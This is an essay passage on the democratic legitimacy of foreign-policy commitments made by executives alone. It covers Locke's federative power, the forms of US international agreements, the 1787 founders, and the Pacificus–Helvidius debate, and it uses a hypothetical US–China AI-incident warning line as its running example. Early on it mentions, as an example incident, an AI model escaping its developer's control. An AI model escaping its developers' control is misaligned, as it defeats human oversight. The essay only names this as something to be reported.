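# Whether Foreign-Policy Commitments Made by Executives Alone Are Democratically Legitimate

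## What makes a foreign commitment legal, binding or democratically legitimate

A foreign-policy commitment is a promise from one government to another, such as to come to its defense, lower a tariff, exchange prisoners or answer the telephone in a crisis. In most democracies the executive (the president, or the prime minister and cabinet, with the officials under them) negotiates these promises, and very often it also gives the final consent without a vote in the legislature. The practice is old and usually lawful. Whether it is democratic is a separate dispute, which goes back at least to 1689, when the English philosopher John Locke named the power over foreign affairs the "federative" power.

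The U.S. Constitution describes one way to make an international agreement, a treaty approved by two-thirds of the senators present, but presidents mostly use others. Stephen Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress, cites estimates that more than 90 percent of the country's international agreements never went to the Senate for that vote. A 2026 draft restatement of the law on The ALI Adviser, an American Law Institute site, reports 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements in the first fifty years under the Constitution, and 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989.

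A study cited in the draft found that 88.3 percent of the agreements reached between 1946 and 1972 rested at least partly on a statute, while 5.5 percent rested on the president's authority only. Presidents therefore did not make all 11,698 agreements alone. None of these counts includes promises that the parties meant to be non-binding.

### Lawful, binding, legitimate

Suppose an American president promises the Chinese government a prompt warning of any dangerous AI incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The promise is legal at home if the Constitution and statutes allow the president to make it. It is binding if it gives the United States a duty under international law, so that silence after an incident would be a breach. Even with both points settled, a citizen could still ask why one person's promise should count as the country's own. That question concerns democratic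 legitimacy, which is a commitment's claim to be accepted as the people's own because of how it was authorized, disclosed and kept answerable to them.

In practice, a commitment can be legal, binding or democratically legitimate without being all three. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, which 35 countries signed, are lawful and contain promises about borders and human rights, but they create no duty in international law. Some treaties bind the United States under international law, but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Mulligan notes that if Congress never does, the country may be in default of its obligation.

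An agreement's legal form also doesn't show how much a government has promised. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, Kal Raustiala (2005) distinguishes legal form from the depth of the changes an agreement requires and from its procedures for checking compliance. A binding treaty may require only what its parties already do. Governments put the Basel Accord on bank capital into effect even though it has no legal force and its drafters never intended it to have any.

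Legality is a weaker guide to legitimacy in this field than in most, because courts have settled so little. No court has held that executive agreements can replace treaties on every subject, and none has said which subjects must go to the Senate. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) argued that it should have been a treaty, a federal appeals court declined to decide, calling the matter a political question. When judges do rule, they give great weight to practices that presidents have long followed and Congress has long tolerated. Because Congress is elected, defenders of executive discretion can fairly call its toleration a kind of consent, but tolerating a practice for decades is much weaker than agreeing to a particular promise, especially one that few members have read.

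### Legitimacy as belief and legitimacy as a standard

The word "legitimacy" has two uses, and people arguing about foreign policy switch between them. For the sociologist Max Weber, a government was legitimate if people believed in its right to rule, which a survey can measure. Most philosophers use the word for a moral standard, which a popular government can fail to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes both uses and a position between them. The political theorist David Beetham held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, whether or not they consider it legitimate.

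A poll showing broad support for an AI warning line would establish acceptance in Weber's sense, but not that anyone had authorized the line. Polls cannot test acceptance of a secret promise, because people cannot accept or reject something they have never heard of. Democratic legitimacy, as defined above, is a moral standard, though acceptance is some evidence that a commitment meets it.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision democratically legitimate. Pure proceduralists hold that a fair democratic process makes a decision legitimate whatever its result, because citizens will never agree on how to judge results. Democratic instrumentalists value the process only as a means to good outcomes, and would in principle give it up for an alternative that produced better ones. Many philosophers combine the two views.

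The encyclopedia also includes a harder case, which Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have raised about climate change and pandemics. They ask whether a decision made without democratic procedure could be legitimate if the threat to life is enormous, the evidence for what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing to act. Anyone who wants a leader to bypass the legislature over AI risk would have to show all three. The second condition is probably the hardest to meet, since people can know that a danger exists without knowing which agreement would reduce it. Peter doubts rule by the knowledgeable for a similar reason, which is that what we know usually leaves more than one political choice open.

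### Input, process and output

Political scientists have a more workable vocabulary, which they developed mainly for the European Union. Fritz Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) takes it from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, requires decisions to come from the preferences of the governed, through elections and representatives. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, requires decisions to solve common problems and serve the common interest, with safeguards against abuse.

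Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added the quality of the process between input and output as a third standard for legitimacy. She calls it "throughput," but "process legitimacy" is a plainer name. It covers how efficiently officials work, whether they answer for their decisions, whether citizens can get information, and whether officials listen to organized groups outside government. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, later argued that good process is necessary for legitimacy but cannot replace input or output.

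An AI warning line could score very differently on each. It might prevent a catastrophe (strong output) even though no legislator had approved it (weak input) and nobody outside two ministries knew who was responsible for answering it (weak process). Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, thinks that strength on one side never fully makes up for a deficit on the other. He adds that the need for legitimation grows with the interests at stake, which helps the defenders of executive discretion. A policy that cuts into life, liberty or property needs a stronger justification than one that leaves everybody better off.

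On that view, a promise to share warnings needs much less legitimacy than a promise to stop training large models. Applying the argument to foreign policy raises a problem, though, because Scharpf was asking why people should obey decisions that go against them, and many foreign commitments give citizens nothing to obey when a leader makes them. A pledge to defend an ally requires nothing of them until war comes, so the stakes must include what the promise may later require.

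### The forms a promise can take

American law has an unusually full set of forms, and they differ mainly in who consents.

For a treaty, the executive negotiates and signs, two-thirds of the senators present consent, and the president ratifies. The Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept in order to go ahead. The House of Representatives has no vote unless carrying out the treaty takes money or a new law. (International lawyers use "treaty" for any binding written agreement between states, so a foreign ministry may use the word for something Washington calls an executive agreement.)

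A congressional-executive agreement needs approval by a simple majority in both houses of Congress, either before or after it is negotiated. Congress approved NAFTA after negotiation, when members could read the text. Advance approval can be much less specific. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 lets the president give aid to friendly countries "on such terms and conditions as he may determine," and a president may rely on wording like that decades after the vote.

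A sole executive agreement also binds the country, but the president makes it on presidential authority alone. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War is an example. The legal basis for a sole executive agreement is strongest where the Constitution gives the president exclusive authority over the subject, as with the recognition of foreign governments, and weakest where Congress has objected. An intermediate type of executive agreement is based on an earlier treaty and relies on the Senate's consent to that treaty.

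A non-binding instrument is a written promise that creates political expectations but no duty under international law. The executive claims the power to make one without anyone else's approval, though Congress has long disputed how far that power extends. The parties have to make clear that they do not intend to be legally bound, because State Department rules presume that an agreement is binding unless there is evidence otherwise. Only the speakers consent to a spoken understanding. It can still be binding, but it is hard to establish what anyone promised.

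The promise to warn of a dangerous AI incident could take any of these forms with almost the same wording. The table shows how American practice treats it in each form, including under the reporting rules that took effect in 2023.

| Form of the promise to warn | Who must consent | Who may read it | Who can end it for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the senators present | Senators before the vote, and normally the public | Presidents claim the power to withdraw alone; the Constitution has no rule on it |
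| Congressional-executive agreement | President and a majority of both houses | Congress before the vote if it approves afterwards, otherwise in a monthly report; the public within 120 days of its taking effect, unless an exemption such as secrecy applies | Whoever the authorizing statute names; where it names nobody, the answer is less certain |
| Sole executive agreement | President | Congress in a monthly report after the fact; the public as above | The president or any successor |
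| Non-binding instrument | President, or officials acting for the president | As above, but only if the promise matters enough to foreign policy and does not rest on military or intelligence powers | The president or any successor, at once |
| Spoken understanding | The leaders or officials who speak | The people in the room, until someone writes it down, as the law requires for an oral agreement that the executive must report | Either side, perhaps without the public noticing |

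Commitments that Congress approves tend to last longer. A president who avoids Congress can act faster, but gives the other government a promise that the next president can drop. Fewer people also get to read the agreement. If the Pentagon ran the warning line under a non-binding memorandum based on its own military powers, these rules would not require anyone to show the text to Congress or the public.

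The example has a real counterpart. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China published separate statements saying that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the wording, which is nearly identical except that the White House wrote "SI," for super intelligence, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI." Huizhong Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page account as light on details. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, two months later, public statements still did not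 specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. On that evidence, the promise belongs near the bottom of the table.

Separate statements from each government are a poor substitute for a shared text. After the US and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House said they had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) pointed out that Chinese statements affirmed neither. Citizens of either country who wanted to know what their leader had promised had to choose between two accounts.

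### Why presidents and prime ministers differ

Making a commitment without the legislature means something different in a presidential system than in a parliamentary one. American voters elect the president separately from Congress and for a fixed term, and Congress cannot dismiss the president over a policy disagreement. The president can therefore claim a personal mandate to conduct diplomacy. Members of Congress can claim one too, because they are also elected, and they may belong to the other party. A president facing a hostile Senate has a strong reason to choose a form of agreement that does not need the Senate's consent.

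Parliament can bring down a prime minister's government with a vote of no confidence, but the prime minister normally commands a majority there, so parliament will usually approve a foreign commitment if asked. Scharpf observes that British-style institutions make it very clear to voters whom to blame and place few constraints on the government. Systems with several separately elected powers guard better against abuse but make it harder for governments to act.

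Defenders of prime ministers can say that parliament renews their authority every day it leaves them in office. Critics answer that it would be odd to treat general confidence in a government as agreement to a pact that its own backbenchers have not seen, and that bringing down a government is a blunt way to object to one promise. Both points seem right, so the power to remove a leader and the power to approve a commitment should be considered separately.

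### Four questions to ask of any commitment

1. *Who authorized it?* The answer may be a vote on the promise itself, a vote long ago on a broadly worded statute, or nothing beyond the executive's own claim of power.
2. *Who can read it?* Legislators may see a text that the public does not, and they may see it only after the promise has taken effect.
3. *Who must answer for it, and who can undo it?* Voters can punish a president at the next election, if there is one to face, and a parliament can remove a prime minister. Neither step cancels the promise.
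4. *Whose duties at home does it change?* If the AI warning line only tells a duty officer to call Beijing, the answer is almost nobody's. But a government can warn only of what it knows, and most of the knowledge sits inside private companies. Making them report incidents within hours, under threat of a penalty, takes a statute, either a new one or an old one that already reaches that far.

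## 1689: Locke's federative power and executive prerogative

John Locke published the *Two Treatises of Government* in 1689, soon after the revolution in which James II lost the English throne and Parliament offered it to William and Mary. In the *Second Treatise*, Locke argues that political authority comes from consent. He was not a democrat in the modern sense. The constitution he sketches in section 213 divides lawmaking power among a hereditary king, a hereditary nobility and an elected assembly. But if rulers have only the power the people gave them, for the people's own purposes, Locke has to explain why one person may commit the whole country abroad. He does so in four short sections of chapter 12.

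### From the state of nature to the executive's prudence

Locke starts from the state of nature, the condition of people who have no common government to settle their disputes. Individuals leave it when they form a commonwealth, but the commonwealth remains in it (section 145). Its members live under law with one another, but toward everybody else "they make one body," and no judge has authority over both that body and its neighbors. An injury to one member obliges the whole community to seek reparation, so if a French captain seizes an English merchant's ship, the dispute becomes England's.

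In section 146 Locke gives the name "federative" to the power over war, peace, alliances and all other dealings with outsiders. The word comes from the Latin *foedus*, a treaty or pact. Locke says readers may call the power something else if they like.

Locke argues in section 147 that laws about how subjects treat each other can come before the actions they concern, because they exist to direct those actions. An English statute cannot direct the king of France. What England ought to do depends on what France does, and French plans and interests keep changing. The federative power is therefore "much less capable to be directed by antecedent, standing, positive laws" than the executive power is, and the people who hold it must rely largely on prudence. Locke makes a similar distinction in section 88. Jonathan Bennett's modernized version of the *Second Treatise* (2005) describes it as a contrast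 between standing laws for offenses at home and judgments on particular circumstances for harms from outside.

None of this establishes who should hold the federative power, because a council can be prudent, and sometimes an assembly can too. Locke therefore needs a separate reason for giving it to the executive, which he offers in section 148. Enforcing the laws and dealing with foreigners both require the force of the community, and he argues that putting that force under two independent commands would sooner or later cause "disorder and ruin."

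That is a good reason for one person to command the army, but a much weaker one for letting one person make the country's agreements. Signing a commercial treaty requires no troops, and a parliament that has to consent to it has only the power to refuse, not to command anyone. James Madison later complained that Locke had taken the English monarchy as his model, and section 148 does read like a defense of an arrangement that Locke's contemporaries already took for granted.

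Adam Smith, lecturing in the 1760s, gave a different account of how the power of war and peace began, according to Poole and Clark's *The Fragile Power of Political Nations* (2025). He traced it to hunting peoples among whom each person had to agree to fight, and said that small councils and kings acquired it later, as public business grew more complicated. Smith's history was largely guesswork, but it suggests that the union of the federative and executive powers was a human arrangement rather than a natural necessity.

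### Prerogative has a different justification

Two chapters later Locke turns to prerogative, the power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it" (section 160). He justifies it on the grounds that the legislature is not always in session, it has too many members to act quickly, and nobody can foresee every accident. For example, a law that protects houses may do harm if it stops an official from pulling one down to keep a fire from spreading (section 159). Where the law gives no direction, the ruler may act "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled to provide for it."

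Locke defines the federative power by its subject, dealings with outsiders, and prerogative by the situation, in which law is missing or would do harm. A king who negotiates a routine fishing treaty while Parliament is sitting uses the federative power, and needs no emergency to justify it. Prerogative can be purely domestic, as when a king orders houses pulled down to stop a fire from spreading. Many of Locke's examples are domestic, including pardoning offenders, summoning Parliament, and giving seats to large towns that had none. The two powers can also overlap, as when an enemy lands while Parliament is not sitting.

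The federative power and prerogative differ most over whether the executive may break the law. Locke allows it under prerogative, in some cases. Nothing in chapter 12 allows it under the federative power. Locke's complaint there is that laws give poor guidance in foreign affairs, which is no reason to disobey the ones that exist. Modern legislatures sit for much of the year and members can return within a day or so, which removes a good part of the case for prerogative. The case for the federative power has weakened less, because foreign governments are as hard to predict as they were in 1689.

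Later writers often conflate federative power with prerogative. Jenkins (2011), in *The Lockean Constitution*, treats ordinary executive power, federative power and prerogative as degrees of discretion on a single scale. Jenkins does this to restrain the executive, reasoning that if prerogative is only an extreme form of discretion, the legislature may oversee it as it oversees the rest. Terminology has added to the confusion. As Poole and Clark point out, Montesquieu reclassified Locke's federative power as a branch of the executive, and British lawyers use "prerogative" for all the Crown's remaining non-statutory powers, including the power to make treaties.

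Merging the two powers can also serve people with the opposite aim. If all foreign policy is prerogative, a leader can claim that an ordinary agreement overrides the law, a license Locke granted for fires and invasions. *Locke on the Federative* (Poole 2017) objects that equating the two would give foreign affairs something of the character of a permanent emergency. A leader who cites an AI emergency as grounds for acting alone is appealing to prerogative, and has to show that the emergency exists.

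### The limits in Locke's text

For Locke, rulers hold both the federative power and prerogative in trust. Power given for a purpose is limited by that purpose, and a ruler who plainly neglects or opposes the purpose forfeits the power (section 149). Because a prince never had a right to use prerogative except for the people's good, they take nothing from him when they define part of it by statute (section 163).

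Locke also ranks the legislature above both the executive and the federative power. In section 153 he says that lawmakers may take back the execution of the laws from those they gave it to, and may punish maladministration. He says the same holds for the federative power, because it and the executive are "both ministerial and subordinate to the legislative." "Ministerial" here means carrying out another's business.

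In England, though, the king had a share in the legislature, since no bill became law without his consent. Locke admits in section 152 that an executive in that position is subordinate only as far as he agrees to be, which will be "but very little." So in 1689 a parliament that disliked the king's treaties could not legislate against them without his assent. A modern legislature whose laws the executive can't ultimately block is in a stronger position than the one Locke knew.

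Locke also limits what a foreign promise can do at home. Only the legislature can make a rule with the force of law, and no oath to a foreign power can oblige a member of society to obey beyond what the laws allow (section 134). The legislature cannot hand its lawmaking power to anyone else (section 141). Neither prince nor legislature may deliver the people into subjection to a foreign power, an act that Locke says dissolves the government (section 217).

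The strictest limit is that government may not take any part of a person's property without the owner's consent (section 138), by which Locke means the consent of the majority, given in person or through elected representatives (section 140). Locke illustrates this in section 139 with an army. A sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general can hang him for deserting, but neither can make him hand over a penny, because the army needs his obedience under fire to serve its purpose and does not need his money.

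Locke writes in section 240 that "the people shall be judge" of whether a ruler has broken their trust, since whoever appoints a deputy must be able to discard one who fails. Where the executive controls whether the legislature meets, Locke sees no judge on earth between the two, and the people's remedy is to "appeal to heaven" (section 168), which means resistance, by force if necessary, rather than an election. He expects them to put up with great mistakes and many bad laws before they resist (section 225). A people could hardly use that remedy against one unwise treaty, so the practical limits on single commitments have to come from the legislature.

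### Treaty-making as law, treaty-making as discretion

Locke named the federative power after treaties rather than war, a choice Poole emphasizes. Thomas Hobbes, in 1651, had compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. Locke's central case is the agreement, a legal act that changes what each side owes the other. Making agreements only makes sense if states can legally bind themselves and usually keep their promises.

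Locke believed something like this about individuals. In section 14, which Poole quotes, Locke says that people in the state of nature must keep their word, because they owe this as human beings and not as members of a society. Commonwealths that are in a state of nature with one another ought to be able to bind one another too. Yet in chapter 12 Locke writes about prudence and skill and says almost nothing about law. Poole thinks that Locke understates the legal half of the subject, and that this makes it seem natural to leave the whole subject to the prince.

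Poole would pair the federative power with the legislature, because both use the collective capacity of the commonwealth, whereas the ordinary executive only carries out what others have decided. By Locke's own principles, giving the federative power to the executive put a superior power in an inferior institution. Poole worries that princes could use foreign policy to bring back the arbitrary rule that Locke shut out everywhere else.

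To show that this isn't hindsight, Poole turns to Henry Neville, a republican who wrote *Plato Redivivus* in about 1681. Neville accepted that some powers need a small body able to act fast and in secret. He proposed moving four of them, including foreign affairs and the armed forces, to separate parliamentary councils. The king or his representative would chair each council, members would serve short terms that could not be extended, and all would answer to Parliament. Nobody tried the plan, and Poole concedes that we have no idea whether it would have worked. But it shows that an Englishman of the 1680s could imagine discretion in foreign affairs without giving it to the king alone.

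I would separate two claims here.

The first claim, that a treaty is a legal act, seems right. The second, that the legislature should therefore share in making it, doesn't follow without a further premise, because a company's manager can sign a binding contract without a shareholders' vote. Poole has to assume that making a promise on behalf of everyone is more like making a law than managing an office. That is plausible for a treaty that fixes the terms of trade for a generation, but much less so for an exchange of prisoners.

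Poole's complaint that Locke identified no institutional controls also looks too strong beside section 153, and Poole has since softened it. In *The script of alliance* (2021), Poole writes that Locke plays down the legal side only "on one reading." In 2025, Poole and Clark wrote that Locke had no doubt the legislature could oversee the federative power in roughly the same way as ordinary executive power. The complaint still holds for procedure, because Locke lets the legislature punish a bad use of the power but provides no regular way for it to learn of a treaty or vote on one.

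Mark Goldie reads Locke as a critic of state power who also defended an activist executive and gave legitimacy to the "fiscal-military state" that the revolution brought in. On this reading, the community authorizes the executive and federative powers as surely as it does the legislature; defense against foreign threats requires a ruler with discretion, and politics needs practical judgment as well as lawmaking. Harvey Mansfield goes further in a passage that Jenkins quotes, holding that only the public good, as the people interpret it, limits Locke's executive.

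Goldie reasonably argues that an executive can have authority to act without a vote because the people who set up the constitution gave it that authority. But they gave it on conditions, one of which is subordination to the legislature. The executive is then like a ship's captain, who decides the course without consulting the owners, though they can still forbid a port or dismiss the captain. This kind of autonomy fits section 153 well enough, but Mansfield's kind does not, at least for the federative power. Ward (2005), in *Locke on Executive Power and Liberal Constitutionalism*, takes an intermediate position, in which a constitution superior to ordinary legislation keeps even prerogative within fundamental legal limits.

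### Directing in advance and approving afterwards

Locke's claim that standing laws guide foreign policy badly, even if correct, does not rule out a legislative vote on a finished agreement. His objection in section 147 is to "antecedent" laws, because lawmakers cannot write instructions for a negotiation before they know what the other side will do. Once there is a text, the other side has said what it will accept, and members can read the terms much as they would read a bill.

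Defenders of executive discretion have a better reply than the one Locke gave them. A vote on a treaty is an act of foreign policy. If Parliament rejects the text, the other government may offer more, walk away, or ally with an enemy. Predicting which will happen takes exactly the judgment that Locke wanted to leave to the executive. The other government may also hold back its best offer if it expects Parliament to reopen the bargain. Both problems are real, and they show that approving a treaty requires prudence and that ministers should explain to members what a refusal would probably lead to. But they don't show that only the executive has prudence, which Locke never claims.

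Speed and secrecy are separate arguments for letting the executive act alone, and they cover fewer cases. If an offer expires tonight, the executive may be justified in signing it alone. But on Locke's own account of prerogative, haste excuses this only until the legislature can conveniently meet. A ten-year alliance can usually wait until then, or the executive can sign it on condition that the legislature later agrees.

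Long agreements raise a further difficulty for Locke's defenders. A treaty that fixes what England must do for twenty years is itself a standing rule, made before anyone knows how foreigners will behave. If foreigners' designs vary too much for a statute to guide the king, he can't be confident about a twenty-year promise either. Unpredictability is a reason to leave day-to-day decisions with the executive, such as when to send an envoy or how to answer a threat, but a poor reason to let the executive give up the country's freedom to decide later.

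Lawmakers can also set limits in advance without knowing what a foreign government intends. For example, a statute can forbid ministers to promise troops without a vote. Locke leaves room for such limits, because he says only that prudence must govern foreign affairs "in great part."

Still, Locke does not support critics of executive discretion on every point, since he does not require a parliamentary vote on treaties anywhere in these chapters. The legislature may insist on one, because it is supreme, or it may leave the matter to the executive.

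### A pact that needs a tax or restricts property

Suppose the king promises a Dutch ally £300,000 a year for ten years to fight France, and also promises to stop English merchants from selling goods in French ports. The federative power lets him negotiate and sign the agreement. If Parliament has already voted money that he may spend on alliances, he can begin to pay. If the subsidy needs a new tax, section 140 requires the consent of the people's representatives. The king's signature cannot replace their vote, because no one gave him authority over the taxpayers' money.

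The trade ban is less simple because Locke, in section 139, distinguishes taking property from making laws to regulate it. Merchants under a ban keep their cloth but lose a market, so the ban is probably regulation, and the rule about taxes does not directly apply. But regulation still requires a law, which only the legislature can make. If the king's officers seize the cloth, they are taking property and need consent for that reason too. The same would apply to a pact that made companies switch off machines they own.

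Prerogative might fill part of the gap. Locke's example of the burning street looks like a precedent, because the official who pulls down the house destroys an innocent man's property without anyone's consent. Locke does not reconcile this with section 138. The most likely explanation is that the official acts against an immediate danger and takes nothing for the government's use. On that basis, a king might hold ships in port for some weeks while Parliament assembles, if letting them sail would help an invasion already under way. It would be hard to justify a ten-year ban this way, and harder still to justify a tax, which takes property for the government's use.

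If Parliament then meets and refuses, no English subject owes the subsidy. But England made the promise as "one body," and if promises bind states, as Poole argues, the Dutch have a fair complaint. The king has left Parliament to choose between passing a tax it dislikes and breaking a promise it did not make. A defender can answer that the Dutch took the risk, since they knew, or could have found out, that English kings need Parliament for money. That answer protects the taxpayer's legal position, but members still vote under pressure that the king created without asking them.

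To remedy this, Parliament could vote the £300,000 for a named ally before the king signs, or the treaty could make payment conditional on a vote. Parliament could not give the king general permission to levy whatever taxes future treaties may require, because under section 141 the legislature cannot give its lawmaking power away. Jenkins allows that a Lockean legislature might grant the executive limited power to make rules, with guidelines for its use. Such a grant differs from a general permission because members can tell roughly what they are agreeing to.

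The requirement of consent to taxes also limits foreign policy, because wars cost money. A king may pledge soldiers to an ally, and Locke's general may order them to their deaths, but Parliament has to vote their pay. This check doesn't apply to a promise that needs neither money nor a new law. The king could secretly agree to stay neutral while France invaded a neighbor, and no tax bill would bring the agreement before Parliament. Locke insists in sections 136 and 137 that laws must be public so that people know their duty, but he has no matching rule for treaties.

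## 1787–1796: the American founders divide the power to make treaties

In eighteenth-century Britain the king could commit the country to a treaty without asking Parliament. William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), a standard law book on both sides of the Atlantic, describes the king as the "delegate or representative of his people" in foreign affairs. Any agreement he made with another state bound the whole nation, and no other power in the kingdom could lawfully delay, resist or annul it. Blackstone argued that the people of one country cannot bargain as a crowd with the people of another, and that foreign rulers would hesitate to sign anything that a popular assembly might later revise.

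The king represented his people in making treaties, but they had not elected him and could not vote him out. Blackstone offers impeachment as the safeguard. Parliament could punish ministers for advising a treaty that it later judged harmful or dishonorable, but the treaty still stood.

The Americans who met in Philadelphia in 1787 to write a constitution kept much of this. They wanted one officer to conduct negotiations, accepted that a finished treaty should bind everybody, and kept impeachment. But they no longer let one person alone consent to a treaty. Midway through the Convention, a working draft gave treaty-making to the Senate alone, and the delegates added the president later, according to The Heritage Guide to the Constitution's *Treaty Clause*. They also rejected a proposal that no treaty should bind the country until a law ratified it, which would have given the House of Representatives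 a vote.

The new Constitution also made treaties part of "the supreme law of the land," alongside federal statutes. Whoever consented to a treaty might therefore be consenting to rules that judges would enforce against Americans. A British treaty, by contrast, could not normally change a subject's legal rights without an act of Parliament.

### Jay's case for secrecy

John Jay, who was in charge of foreign affairs under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, thought the country had suffered badly from leaks and delay. In *The Federalist 64* (1788), one of the newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the new Constitution, he argued that negotiations sometimes need "perfect secrecy and immediate dispatch." He thought some informants would trust a president to protect them but not a senate, let alone a large assembly. He also thought negotiators sometimes had to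 act within hours, because a lost battle or the death of a prince could change what the other side would accept.

Jay limited this argument. He wrote that the matters most in need of secrecy and speed are usually "preparatory and auxiliary measures," which are important only because they help the negotiation succeed. The president can handle those alone, and can summon the Senate at any time if something needs its consent. This reasoning justifies keeping an informant's name or an opening offer secret, but not hiding the finished terms from the senators who have to vote on them.

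Other critics held that only legislators should make anything with the force of law. Jay replied that court judgments bind people too, though no legislature passes them, and that the people may give the treaty power to whatever body they choose. Some wanted Congress to be able to repeal treaties at will. Jay answered that "a treaty is only another name for a bargain," and that no nation would accept a bargain that bound it absolutely but bound the United States only as long as Americans pleased.

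Jay's reasons for trusting the president and Senate with treaties are harder for a modern supporter of democracy to use. State legislatures chose senators then, and special electors chose the president. Jay preferred this to direct election because he thought zealous partisans could exploit voters' ignorance. Since 1913 the Constitution has required that senators be elected directly by voters. The Senate now has a better democratic claim to approve treaties than it had in 1788, but that claim rests on the kind of election Jay distrusted.

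### Hamilton's distrust of a four-year president

Three weeks after Jay's essay, Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist, no. 75* (1788) that the power to make treaties belonged properly to neither the legislature nor the executive. He reasoned that legislators prescribe rules for society, while the executive carries those rules out and directs the common strength. A treaty does neither, because it is a contract between sovereigns whose legal force comes from "the obligations of good faith." He thought the executive was the better negotiator, but that treaties were so important, and so like laws in their effect, that at least part of the legislature should share in making them.

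Hamilton wrote that giving the whole power to make treaties to a president elected for four years would be "utterly unsafe and improper." He argued that a hereditary king might oppress his people but has too much at stake in his kingdom to betray it to foreign powers. A president of modest means, who will soon be a private citizen again, might take a bribe or trade the country's interests for foreign help in advancing himself. Hamilton expected most presidents to be able and honest, but he did not want the country's safety to depend on it.

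Hamilton's reasoning counts against the modern argument that a president who wins a national election has a mandate to commit the country alone, because he saw the president's brief time in office as part of the problem. Defenders of that argument can point out that disclosure rules and a free press make bribery riskier than it was in 1788. Those protections do less to restrain ambition, since a president can accept poor terms to announce a success before an election without taking a bribe.

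Hamilton did not want the Senate to act alone either, because foreign governments would give less weight to the Senate's agent than to the president. He opposed including the House because he thought its membership was too large and changed too quickly for secrecy or a steady policy. He also objected that members would have to stay in session for long periods to approve a treaty at each stage. That objection has little force if the House votes only once, on a finished text.

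### The Neutrality Proclamation of 1793

In February 1793 revolutionary France declared war on Britain. The United States had been France's ally since 1778, and a guarantee in their treaty could have drawn the country into the war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Senate Approves the 1795 Jay Treaty* (2026) describes how President George Washington's cabinet agreed on staying out but disagreed about why. Hamilton, then treasury secretary, thought that the fall of the French monarchy released the country from the alliance. Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson held that treaties bind nations, whoever governs them. On April 22 Washington announced, without a vote of Congress, that the country would stay out of the war and stop its citizens from helping either side.

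The proclamation was not a treaty, but two foreign powers learned from it what to expect, and it settled for the time being what an existing treaty required. Hamilton defended it that summer in seven newspaper essays signed "Pacificus." At Jefferson's urging, James Madison answered with five signed "Helvidius," according to Mount Vernon's *Pacificus/Helvidius Letters*.

In *Pacificus, no. 1* (1793), Hamilton noted that Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the legislative powers "herein granted," while Article II gives the president "the executive Power" without those two words. He therefore took the presidential powers listed afterwards as the main examples of a broader grant. He now treated treaty-making and declaring war as executive by nature, which made the Senate's share in treaties and Congress's power to declare war exceptions, to be interpreted narrowly. He concluded that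 everything else in foreign affairs was for the president, including the judgment that the French alliance did not oblige the country to fight.

Hamilton accepted that this could put pressure on Congress. A president who receives a new government's ambassador may bring an old alliance back into operation, which in some cases would give Congress a duty to declare war. Congress remained free to decide for itself, but the president could create "an antecedent state of things" that ought to weigh in its decision. Locke had argued that antecedent laws are a poor guide for the executive abroad, whereas Hamilton described the executive acting first and lawmakers having to take those acts into account.

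Hamilton also had a narrower defense of the proclamation. The president must see that the laws are faithfully executed, treaties are laws, and nobody can execute a law without first interpreting it. Hamilton said that this alone would have justified the proclamation, but he argued for the broader theory anyway, and Madison attacked that theory.

Madison replied in *"Helvidius" No. I* (1793) that an executive act presupposes a law to execute. He argued that a treaty has the force of a new law, which courts must apply, rather than carrying out an existing one. Calling treaty-making executive therefore lets the executive legislate: "In theory, this is an absurdity — in practice a tyranny." If the power is mostly legislative, the rule that exceptions are interpreted narrowly applies to the president's share. Madison saw the Senate's two-thirds requirement as compensation for leaving out the House.

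Madison said Hamilton had found the doctrine in Britain, where making treaties and declaring war were royal prerogatives. He wrote that regard for the English government had "warped" both Locke and Montesquieu, and added in a footnote that royalism had clouded Locke's reasoning about prerogative. He finished by quoting a long passage from *Federalist* 75, without mentioning that Hamilton had written it.

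In 1788 Hamilton called it "arbitrary" to class treaty-making as an executive power, but in his 1793 "Pacificus" essays he classed it that way himself. He still held that treaties require the Senate's consent. A president who wants to conclude binding agreements alone can use Hamilton's method of reading the Constitution, but not his conclusion about treaties.

Madison was less successful against Locke. English habits may explain why Locke was content to leave foreign affairs with the king, but that explanation doesn't rebut his point that foreign governments are unpredictable. Madison came closer to rebutting it when he allowed the executive to conduct "preliminary communications" with other governments, since unpredictability matters most at that stage.

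Madison's later essays, excerpted in *Helvidius Nos. 1, 2, and 4*, rely less on definitions. He argues that war gives the executive money to spend, offices to fill and glory, so the person who would direct a war is a bad judge of whether to start one. He adds that the sole power to make peace would tempt "a single citizen" too much. Hamilton had made much the same argument about treaties in *Federalist* 75.

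### The House asks for Jay's papers

British warships seized American merchant ships despite American neutrality, and in 1794 Washington sent Jay to London to negotiate. Republican senators asked what Jay's instructions were, but the Federalist majority voted the request down. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, the Senate lost any settled right to advise the president before talks begin as a result of that vote.

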